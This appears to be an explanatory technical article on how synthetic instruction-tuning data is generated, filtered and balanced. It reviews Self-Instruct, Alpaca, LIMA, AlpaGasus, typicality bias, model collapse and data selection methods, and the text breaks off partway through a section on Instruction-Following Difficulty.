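# Quality control and domain coverage in synthetic instruction data

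## How synthetic instruction data is made

Synthetic instruction data consists of requests and answers that a language model writes and developers use to train a model to do what users ask. Most builders of small chat models rely on it because people are slow and expensive. Inventing a good request takes imagination, and answering it can take an expert. But a collection written by a model can be full of errors. Even an accurate one can leave out whole subjects, repeat a handful of requests, or include only easy ones. Researchers disagree about which of these faults to worry about first. Some would keep only the best examples, some would make sure every domain is present, and others think the fit between the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them matters more than either.

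### From base model to assistant

A base model is a network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. It can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions. *It's All Training* (2026) describes two models of 600 million parameters, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. Neither produced valid answers to multiple-choice questions. Further training on about 140,000 conversations and exam questions fixed the format, but both models still scored at chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, so the extra training had added very little knowledge.

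That extra training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take an existing model and adjust it until it assigns high probability to the answers in a set of examples. Written out, they look for the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i};\,\theta)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $x$ is an instruction and any accompanying material, and $y$ is the answer, a string of $|y|$ tokens (words or fragments of words). The token in position $i$ is $y_i$, and $y_{<i}$ is all the answer tokens before it. $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and $P$ is the probability that the model with those parameters gives to the next token of the answer. The logarithm is 0 when the right token has a probability of 1, and falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches 0. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives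 them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the sum of the logarithms is about −3.0; raising the second probability to 0.5 brings the sum to about −1.4.

The instruction appears only to the right of the bar, as a condition, so the student gets no practice at writing requests. This is still the usual convention. The recipes in *TrajLong* (2026) and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) both compute the loss only on the assistant's side of the conversation. The formula has no term for truth, so training fits a false answer in the same way as a true one. Each answer token adds one term to the sum, so a domain with 1% of the answer tokens supplies 1% of the terms.

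Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, use the now-common terms "teacher" for the model that writes the answers and "student" for the model that trains on them. In many pipelines the teacher also writes the instructions. The teacher and student can be the same model, as they were in the pipeline that much of the later work derives from.

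### Self-Instruct, step by step

Wang, Kordi and colleagues presented the Self-Instruct pipeline in *SELF-INSTRUCT* (2022). They used GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. The process runs as a loop around a pool of tasks.

The pool starts with 175 seed tasks written by the researchers and their labmates, each with one worked example. To get new instructions, the program draws eight existing ones from the pool, six written by people and two generated by GPT-3 in earlier rounds. It lists them as numbered tasks, and GPT-3 continues the list from number nine. The researchers included the two machine-written instructions to make the new ones more varied.

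GPT-3 then writes one or more instances of each instruction, each with an input (which can be empty) and an output. For most tasks it writes the input first. That order worked badly for classification because the examples leaned towards one label. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. GPT-3 therefore identifies the classification tasks in a separate step, using 31 labelled examples as a guide. For these tasks it lists the possible labels first and then writes an input to fit each.

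The last step is a filter that adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into a score from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). "Write a poem about a dog" and "Write a poem about a cat" share five of six words and score 0.83, so the filter would reject the second. "Summarise this article" and "Give a short overview of the text below" score 0, so it would keep both, although they ask for much the same thing. The pipeline also removes instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", instructions of extreme length, outputs that only repeat the input, and instances that pair the same input with different outputs.

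Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) point out in *SEDI-INSTRUCT* that none of these rules tests whether an answer is right. They also report that, under the overlap rule, keeping 10,000 instructions required generating 24,000. About 58% of the output was discarded, and the proportion grew as the pool filled up. Loosening the threshold to 0.85 cut the loss to roughly 20%.

### What came out, and what it did to the student

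The loop yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, at a cost of about $600 in fees to OpenAI. The outputs were short, 18.9 words on average. To see how good they were, one of the researchers checked 200 instructions picked at random, with one instance each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
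| Is everything valid? | 54% |

With 200 examples, the sampling error on the 58% is about seven percentage points either way, and a single judge with a stake in the result marked them. Even so, it is clear enough that GPT-3 was good at inventing tasks but much worse at completing them.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all the data, including the faulty examples, giving the instruction tokens zero weight as in the formula above. They tested the model on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language-processing tasks with written definitions. They again used ROUGE-L, this time to compare the model's answers with reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. The version of InstructGPT they compared it with, an OpenAI model trained on human-written demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8.

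Data that is wrong nearly half the time can still teach a model how to respond. Wang and colleagues observe that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct. They also report that the untrained model usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. Such a model can improve a great deal by learning to give a short, relevant reply and then end it, and a wrong answer in the right format teaches that about as well as a right one. The gain on these tasks also levelled off after only hundreds of instructions, which is hard to explain if the model was learning facts. On a second test, 252 requests of the kind users might bring (emails, social media posts, code), human ratings kept improving until about 16,000 instructions and then nearly flattened.

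The errors still made the fine-tuned model worse. In another experiment, the researchers kept the same instructions and inputs but had a stronger model, the third version of InstructGPT, rewrite every output. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the rewritten data did 10% better in the human ratings than when fine-tuned on the original data.

### Alpaca and the stronger teacher

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) built a dataset on that idea. It kept the 175 seed tasks but replaced the teacher with text-davinci-003, OpenAI's name for the same third version of InstructGPT. The student was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. *Alpaca* also simplified the pipeline by having the teacher write twenty instructions per call, dropping the classification step, and generating only one instance per instruction. Generating 52,000 instructions with answers cost less than $500. The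 first fine-tuning run took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

Alpaca became famous for its low price, but its change of teacher mattered more for quality. When a model trains on its own output, the answers contain only what it could already produce. A stronger teacher can supply facts and reasoning that are beyond the student, though whether a small student can learn them is disputed. The teacher can also pass on its habits. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to the short outputs of its teacher, text-davinci-003.

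Five of the authors judged a blind comparison of student and teacher on the 252 requests from Self-Instruct. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the teacher won 89. The test was small, and it measured how the answers read more than how much the student knew. In an example from the same announcement, Alpaca names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. The dataset also contained many errors, and it became the standard dataset for filtering experiments.

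### The open datasets of 2025 and 2026

Teacher models now normally write the answers in synthetic instruction data. The source of the requests has changed most. Ichinose and colleagues compare several public datasets, including Magpie-Pro, in which a Llama 3 model wrote both the request and the answer in all 299,912 pairs. Other datasets pair requests that people typed into public chatbots with new answers from a teacher model.

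Large collections combine the two. The instruction set behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 2.15 million prompts. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots, and many of the rest are synthetic. Where the old answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *Olmo 3* kept the prompts and replaced the answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. For the reasoning version of the model, it added the check that Self-Instruct lacked, at least where a machine can do it. A teacher model wrote up to 16 solutions to a programming problem, and only those that passed a set of tests, also written by a model, were kept.

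Developers also reuse each other's data. NVIDIA released a collection for reuse alongside *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *Motif 3* (2026) uses a fine-tuning corpus drawn mainly from datasets in the same Nemotron family. A gap in a popular dataset can therefore recur in many models trained on it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a more varied mix of public data, human-written prompts and synthetic instructions from stronger teacher models. Some developers still use self-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that answers often came from older versions of the same model, particularly where a response should rest on what the model itself knows.

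The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MNN team, describes a more targeted loop for a very small student model, with 300 million parameters. The team fine-tunes the model, and software agents sort its failed answers into a taxonomy of 1,511 categories, set a quota of new examples for each weak category, and generate them. This loop produced only 116,600 of the 3.16 million examples in the final set; the rest came from existing open datasets.

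### Four things that "quality" can mean

Wang and colleagues' audit of quality measured correctness. Other researchers use "quality" to mean difficulty, variety or breadth, and much of the disagreement over how to select data comes from switching between these meanings. When preparing text for pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, the MNN team label each document separately for domain, quality (by which they mean cleanliness, coherence and learning value), density of knowledge, difficulty and style. They don't merge the labels into one score because they want to control how much of each kind of text goes in and when. For instruction data, four properties are worth separating, and each can occur without the others.

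An example is correct if the request makes sense and the answer is right. In one example that passed the Self-Instruct audit, the task is to count the letters and vowels in the word "hello", and the output correctly gives 5 and 2. Ten thousand copies of this simple task with other words in place of "hello" would be just as correct but add almost nothing new.

Depth is how much knowledge or reasoning an example demands and its answer supplies, or how many constraints the example sets and its answer meets. Another item in the audit asks how to buy a car with bitcoin anonymously. The answer gives a multi-step procedure in which the buyer prepares a transaction and the seller signs it with the seller's own private key. A reader needs some understanding of cryptography to follow the procedure, and more to see that it fails because only the buyer's key can release the buyer's coins. A dataset of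 variations on this question would be deep, but also wrong, repetitive and limited to a small area of finance.

The other two properties apply only to sets of examples. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another by some measure, which has to be stated because the result depends on it. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of questions like who won the men's World Cup in 1998 (answered "Brazil"), how long each half of a match lasts ("30 minutes"), and whether a goalkeeper may pick up a deliberate back-pass from a teammate's foot ("yes"). The set is very diverse by ROUGE-L because hardly any two questions share their wording, but the questions are all shallow and about football, and the answers are all wrong.

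Domain coverage is how much of the range of users' subjects and tasks the data includes, and in what proportions. A dataset could include law, medicine, programming and music in the proportions in which people ask about them, yet always make the same request: "Give a one-word definition of tort", then of insulin, recursion and sonata. If every answer were wrong, the dataset would still cover the subjects, but it would have neither varied tasks nor correct answers. Because the requests differ only in the last word, every pair would score above 0.8 on ROUGE-L. The Self-Instruct filter would keep the first request and reject all the others, but it would let nearly all of the football questions through.

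## Why capable models write narrow or shallow data

A filter can only select from what the teacher model has written. If the teacher never wrote about tort law, no overlap threshold will add it to the dataset. Teachers repeat the same subjects and the same easy requests, even when they can handle thousands of others. This has several causes, all of which can affect the same dataset.

### Seeds and feedback

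A teacher model imitates the examples in its prompt, which is why developers include them, but it copies their proportions as well as their format. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) tested this on tables of records, where proportions are easy to count, and found that skewed examples in the prompt produced skewed rows in the output. The main prompt asked for samples that mirrored the examples, but the skew also carried over with a second prompt that asked only for two realistic samples of recidivism data. With Mistral-7B and Granite-8B, the gap between groups widened as the share of biased examples rose, while F1, an accuracy score, stayed stable, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

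Instructions can vary more than table rows. Wang and colleagues found that many Self-Instruct instructions shared little wording with even the most similar of the 175 seeds. But they also found that the 20 most common main verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of all the instructions, so at most 80 verb-object pairs covered about 7,300 of them.

The clustering is easier to see within one subject. Xu, Samia and Liu (2026), in *DS²-Instruct*, ran a version of Self-Instruct on mathematics with human-written seed questions and a much stronger teacher, Qwen2.5-72B. The output clustered around the verbs "calculate", "solve" and "find", with objects like "expression" and "equation". Their method, which replaces the seeds with keywords, gave a far wider spread. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds, because the method also specifies what kind of thinking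 each question should require. The seedless data was still uneven. In the set they made for one maths benchmark, a verb-object pair occurred 6.2 times on average with a standard deviation of 149, which is only possible if at least one pair occurred thousands of times.

Feeding the output back into the prompt strengthens the teacher's bias toward certain topics. Suppose 30% of the human-written seeds are about cooking, and the teacher writes about cooking 1.2 times as often as its prompt would suggest (an invented figure). With only human seeds in the prompt, 36% of the output is about cooking. With two machine-written examples in every eight, as in Self-Instruct, the share settles at about 39%. If all eight came from the previous round, it would rise to 36%, 43%, 52% and then 62% over four rounds. In this example, the six human-written examples greatly limit the drift. The overlap filter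 would do little to prevent the increase, since a new recipe request in new words passes.

### Preference training and the typical answer

Output can be narrow even without seeds. *GenQA* (Chen, Qadri and colleagues, 2024) asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for a random colour 1,000 times and got 33 different ones. The model could name many more. When the prompt made it list 100 colours and then print the one at a random position, 1,000 runs gave 383 different colours. Adding a second list, of 100 variants of the chosen colour, raised that to 782.

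Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of this narrowness to preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually collect judgements of which answers people prefer, and train the model to produce more of that kind. Zhang and colleagues argue that people like text that feels familiar, so their ratings reward typical answers over unusual ones of the same quality. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

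$$R=u(x,y)+\alpha\log P_0(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

$R$ is the reward, $u$ is how good answer $y$ really is for request $x$, and $P_0$ is the probability the base model gives that answer, a proxy for how typical it is. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the request.

Preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from the base model. The best solution is known to be proportional to $P_0\,e^{R/\beta}$. Putting the biased reward into it turns the typicality term into another power of $P_0$, and the noise cancels. The trained model's probability for an answer, $P_1$, is then

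$$P_1\;\propto\;P_0^{\,\gamma}\; e^{u/\beta}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ equals $1+\alpha/\beta$. Among equally good answers, only the first factor varies. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. "Write me a task" has an enormous number of equally good answers, so the effect should be noticeable there.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality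 to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those, so the bias isn't confined to human raters.

The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more probable, so some of the measured "bias" may be good judgement. The test also used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so substituting 0.57 into the formula does not give $\gamma$.

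### How sharpening loses rare topics

Suppose $\gamma$ is 2, as it is when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, and a base model asked for a task picks one of three topics with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring these gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The smallest topic has lost nearly four fifths of its share, although nobody judged it worse. This example treats each topic as a single answer. Since the formula acts on whole answers, a topic that the base model spreads over many different answers would lose even more.

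A dataset can miss rare topics even without sharpening. If each sample has probability $p$ of being about a topic, the chance that the topic appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.0001$, that is about 10% in 1,000 samples and 63% in 10,000. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 samples, and even then the dataset may hold only one example. A thousand topics this rare would together make up a tenth of all requests, and a dataset of 10,000 samples would miss about 370 of those topics.

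Sharpening makes the rare topic much harder to find. If its probability of 0.0001 is taken from the smallest of the three above, squaring all the probabilities and renormalizing lowers it to about 0.00000002. The chance that the topic appears in 10,000 samples then falls from 63% to roughly 0.02%, so finding it by generating more samples the same way becomes impractical.

### Where the variety goes, and how much a prompt can recover

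Supervised fine-tuning probably narrows a model too, before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues tested poem writing in Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from each training stage. They converted each poem to an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. With a plain request, the version after supervised fine-tuning scored 20.8%, and the version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, scored 10.8%. Each stage roughly halved diversity, and typicality bias in the ratings can explain only the second drop.

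Other results suggest a different cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output more or less varied than its target data, depending on the model and the dataset, which would explain the disagreement. This finding also fits a case described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If a model trained on narrow data is then used to generate another dataset, that dataset can be narrow too.

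The colour experiment suggests that much of the lost variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask for several answers at once with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a spread of jokes. On the poem task, this kept Tulu 3's diversity at around 30% after DPO. When simply asked to name a US state, models repeated California and Texas, but with the new prompt, one model's stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large body of web text.

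In another experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote sets of 1,000 maths questions, and a separate model supplied the solutions. Student models averaged 32.8% on three benchmarks without fine-tuning, but 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time. Training on questions requested in lists raised the average to 34.3%, and training on questions produced with versions of Verbalized Sampling raised it to between 36.1% and 37.5%.

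It is less clear how much the probabilities add to the list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, lists 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01, so the list accounted for nearly all of the gain. For poems, the probabilities contributed more (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found Verbalized Sampling about as good as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and 100 answers to simple questions, the plain list covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the list with probabilities 87.2%, though placing the prompt differently put the list with probabilities slightly ahead.

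### Teachers from different developers

When one teacher model keeps giving the same answer, adding other teachers may help less than one might hope, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot logs and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. They compared embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for very similar texts. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max, which come from separate companies, reached 0.82. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with synthetic text as possible reasons, but they didn't test either.

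Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they have no subject in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison from answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The excess repetition is therefore real, but much smaller than it appeared in the original comparison. The lowest average similarities between models are about the same as those between two answers with different ideas.

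Nobody yet knows how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. When they counted the metaphors for time in models' answers, a river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study's models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit accurately. Even so, adding a second teacher model to a dataset would mostly repeat the same metaphor. More adventurous prompts cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that express a clear idea, but did not significantly raise the number of different ideas.

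Mixing models helps up to a point. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang et al., 2026) compared comments on YouTube videos generated by 35 models from nine developers with over 2 million human comments. Variety rose sharply with the first few models and then levelled off. Models from the same developer were more alike than models from different ones, so adding a model from a second developer adds more variety than adding another from the first. Changing one model's sampling settings made no significant difference.

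Telling a single model which aspect of the video to write about produced more varied subject matter than using many models without such guidance. Mixing models did more to vary tone, emotion and humour. The human comments were still the most varied overall. Small sets of generated comments could match or beat them, but lost variety faster as the sets grew, which may be a problem for datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples. None of these experiments had several teacher models invent instructions, so it is still unclear how much mixing helps with that task.

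### What users bring

People bring material to a chatbot, such as half an email thread or a spreadsheet with a broken formula. They also misspell the drug they are asking about, or type "make it better" and expect the model to infer what "it" is. A teacher model inventing a request has to invent the material too, and it often invents very little. In the Self-Instruct data, 44% of the instances had no input, and the inputs in the rest averaged 12.7 words. GPT-3's tendency to avoid inventing ungrammatical sentences is part of the same pattern.

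Cleaning can remove whatever messy requests the data contains. Xu and colleagues have the teacher answer each new instruction several times and discard the instruction if the answers differ too much, which they take as a sign of ambiguity. That is sensible for exam questions, but it would always delete a request like "make it better". Jiang and colleagues started from real logs, yet kept only single-turn English requests of 15 to 200 characters and reworded the ambiguous ones. This suited their experiment, but a seed set built the same way would contain no long documents, follow-up questions or vague requests.

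The logs also show that users' needs are hard to list in advance. Jiang and colleagues drew up 17 subcategories of open-ended request from a sample of about 100, and GPT-4o then found 314 more in the full set of 26,070. All this evidence is indirect, and weaker than the evidence on seeds or typicality, because none of these studies directly compares invented requests with real ones.

### Easy tasks

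When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini for a question about cultural anthropology, they were likely to get one about the field itself, such as who its father is or which textbook is best known. Such questions and their answers each fit on one line. They are also common in quizzes and study guides, so a model that favours typical text will favour them. A hard task takes more work to set up. For a question about a disputed inheritance, the teacher model must invent a family, a will and a reason for the dispute before it can begin on the answer. Chen and colleagues got better questions by asking for one that needed expertise in the subfield but was not about it.

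Xu and colleagues assign each question one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. Student models trained on these questions did better on four benchmarks than those trained on questions written without the levels, which suggests that the teacher model could write more useful questions than it did by default.

Their agreement check has the opposite effect. If the teacher solves a hard problem in four attempts out of ten and gives six different wrong answers in the rest, a rule that requires half the answers to agree discards the problem, even though the most common answer is right. The same rule keeps an easy problem that the teacher always solves. The final dataset is therefore more accurate than the raw output, but also easier. The teachers in these two studies, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B, are far behind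 the models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the tendency is in current models.

### Repeated training on generated data

The narrowing accumulates when a model trained on one synthetic dataset generates the data for the next model, and so on over several generations. Researchers call this model collapse. Part of the loss comes from random sampling. If each example has a 0.0001 probability of covering a topic, about 37% of datasets of 10,000 examples will miss that topic entirely. If each model learned its topics only from the previous dataset, a missing topic could never come back.

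Sharpening works faster. Squaring the shares of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 again and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.0007. In two generations, the smallest topic falls from one request in ten to fewer than one in a thousand.

Adding real data in every round can prevent collapse without necessarily removing the bias. Suppose half of each new dataset comes from the original distribution and half from the latest model, which still squares the shares it learned. The three topics then settle at about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.05, rather than returning to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The smallest can't fall below half its true share because the real half always supplies that much. For this to work, the real data must contain the rare topic. Developers can also mix real and synthetic data within a text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a model continues passages from a few real opening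 tokens. The resulting text is 91.9% synthetic on average with 5 real tokens and 38.2% with 50.

With one round of data from a strong teacher, the sharpening happens only once, so the smallest topic in the example ends up at 0.02 instead of 0.0007. The student also keeps much of what it learned as a base model, and can often respond on subjects missing from its fine-tuning data. A stronger teacher, as with Alpaca, can also bring in knowledge from outside the loop.

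Training on model-written answers often goes on for more than one round, though. Olmo 3 was trained on GPT-4.1's answers and can in turn generate training data for other models, and the Beam team used answers from older versions of its own model. Human text still enters the process through pre-training and through logs of real requests like WildChat, but only the logs show what people ask a chatbot to do.

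## The case for keeping only the best examples

Because teacher models produce repetitive and incorrect examples, some researchers favour discarding most of their output. They argue that pre-training already gave the base model the knowledge users will ask for, so fine-tuning only needs to show it how an assistant replies. A small, clean set is enough for that, they argue, and bad examples do harm because the student learns to imitate them. Bad examples could do harm even if small sets were not enough, though, and wrong answers would hurt a student even more if it had to learn facts from its fine-tuning data.

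### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples.

People wrote almost all of the text. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 examples, the how-to site wikiHow 200, a Reddit forum for short fiction 150, and a collection of language-processing tasks 50. The researchers wrote the other 200. Each Stack Exchange answer had to be the top one for its question, have a score of at least 10 from the site's users, and be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. The researchers dropped answers that were written in the first person or referred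 to other answers, and sampled so that the popular Stack Exchange sites would not dominate the sample.

People then compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher. These figures include ties, so they preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, though the two datasets differ in source as well as size. This result shows that long, careful human answers can beat a much larger number of short, error-prone ones, but it does not establish whether a thousand more careful answers would have helped.

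Zhou and colleagues tested the effects of data quality, diversity and quantity separately on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used 2,000 examples for the quality and diversity tests because training was less stable with 1,000. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. In the quality test, the model scored about half a point higher when trained on filtered Stack Exchange data than on an unfiltered sample. In the diversity test, it scored higher with the filtered Stack Exchange data than with data from wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways. In the quantity test, increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold did not improve the scores.

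The quality filter removed short and first-person answers along with unpopular ones, so style may account for some of that half point. The quantity test used a single source, and Zhou and colleagues concluded only that more data helps little when the prompts don't also become more varied.

Another of their experiments supports the hypothesis but also shows a risk of small sets. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in ten live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After they retrained it with 30 conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples can hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch, so it probably had the ability already. But the original examples, though excellent, had not brought it out reliably because they included no conversations.

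*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches LIMA's lesson to students, long after the models in the experiment went out of date.

### AlpaGasus

Choosing and writing examples by hand is slow, so *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to select them. ChatGPT graded the accuracy of the answer in each of the 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and explained each grade. The researchers kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, or 17.75% of the dataset.

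ChatGPT's grading caught obvious failures, such as a request to design a company logo with no answer (2.0), but was less reliable on finer distinctions. When the question was whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, it gave 2.0 to the answer "Animal: No, it's a vegetable" because it misread this as calling the banana an animal. A sound paragraph comparing commercial and investment banks got 4.0 because it could have been more detailed, so the filter discarded it. The translation of "Bonne chance" as "Good luck" got 5.0, and a list of soft drinks that included milkshakes twice got 4.5.

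Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the selected examples. They used GPT-4 as an LLM judge to pick the better of two answers, showing it every pair in both orders. On all four test sets, 730 requests in total, the models trained on the selected examples beat both those trained on the full dataset and those trained on a random sample of 9,000. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, with the majority deciding. The model trained on selected data won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times against the one trained on everything. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, leaving out ties, would occur about three times in a thousand.

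Removing only the worst quarter of Alpaca's data made little difference. In another test, with the threshold at 4.0 instead of 4.5, the filter kept 39,000 examples, and the resulting model beat the full-data model on two test sets but showed no advantage on the other two. Most of the gain at 4.5 came from also removing about 30,000 examples that scored exactly 4.0. If the bank comparison is typical, many of those were correct. The highest grades may have gone to fuller answers, which LLM judges tend to prefer.

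Training on a random third or two-thirds of the 9,229 examples gave worse results than training on all of them, and it took about 6,000 examples to match the results from the full Alpaca dataset.

Scores on standard benchmarks moved much less than the judge's preferences. These are for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Random 9,000 | Selected 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
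| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

Models trained on the selected data did better than those trained on the random sample on every measure. On MMLU, however, the selected data gave a score two points lower than the full dataset, and the larger model showed a similar loss (46.12 against 47.89). The 43,000 discarded examples may have contained useful facts, which would be evidence against the view that fine-tuning data carries no knowledge, or they may just have given the model more practice with short factual questions.

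### What the filter did to programming

The AlpaGasus filter removed a disproportionate share of coding examples. Chen and colleagues counted the examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C# before and after filtering. The number fell from 718 to 85, a loss of 88.16%, compared with 82.25% for the whole dataset. At the overall rate, about 127 would have remained.

On one of the test sets, which covers 29 skills, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on selected data equalled or beat the full-data model on 22. Coding was among the seven where it showed no advantage. The small gain on HumanEval is weak evidence, because the benchmark has only 164 problems and each is worth 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues blame the uneven filtering and recommend keeping the data balanced across categories. This explanation is plausible, but even an unbiased filter that kept 18% of the data would have caused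 most of the drop from 718 to 85 coding examples. Only about 42 of the missing examples are due to the filter's bias against code.

In *FiNE*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the bias. They found that LLM graders give lower marks to complex examples because the answers are more often wrong or unhelpful. When they filtered a Chinese version of Alpaca whose answers came from GPT-4, fewer than 1,000 examples remained in the category that combines reasoning, mathematics and code, compared with about 5,000 in other categories.

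One approach is to grade the instruction and the answer separately. A reasonable and difficult instruction stays in the dataset even when its answer is wrong, and a stronger model writes a new answer. Yi-1.5-9B trained on the full dataset scored 4.12 on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test judged by GPT-4. Filtering alone raised the score to 4.40, better answers raised it to 4.51, and adding new examples to increase diversity raised it to 4.85. Filtering accounted for about 38% of the total improvement.

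### Instruction-Following Difficulty

ChatGPT's grades take no account of what the student can already do. An example can be perfectly accurate and still teach it nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed a ranker that uses the student itself, called Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). For an instruction $Q$ and answer $A$, it is

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{L(A\mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

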